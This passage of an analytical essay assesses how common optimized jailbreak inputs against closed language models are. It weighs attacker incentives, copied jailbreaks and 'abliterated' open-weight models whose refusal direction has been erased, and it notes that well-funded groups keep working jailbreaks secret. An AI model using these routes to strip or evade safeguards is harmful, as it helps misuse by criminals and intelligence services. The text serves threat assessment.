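One case can't show how common optimized inputs are. Providers' threat reports are also a poor guide, because they cover only the accounts that providers have caught. If an attacker develops a readable input on an open model, the provider's staff can't easily tell whether a person or an automated search produced it. A year of threat reports that mention no optimized inputs would therefore be only weak evidence that criminals don't use them.

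Attackers' incentives may be a better guide to how serious these attacks are. Someone who can copy a working jailbreak from social media in 15 minutes has little reason to pay to search for one. Someone with suitable hardware can avoid the API by running an "abliterated" model, an open-weight model whose refusals someone has removed, often by erasing the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found. CTC Sentinel's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), a commentary on terrorist misuse of AI, treats these models as a separate problem. For most harmful requests, these routes are easier than any of the optimized attacks on a closed model.

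Optimization makes more sense for an attacker who needs an ability that only the best-defended closed models have, such as finding flaws that no other model can find. Few attackers are in that position, but they include intelligence services and well-funded criminal groups, which can afford far more than $14,000. They also have good reason to keep a working jailbreak secret, since the provider would try to block it as soon as the provider discovered it.
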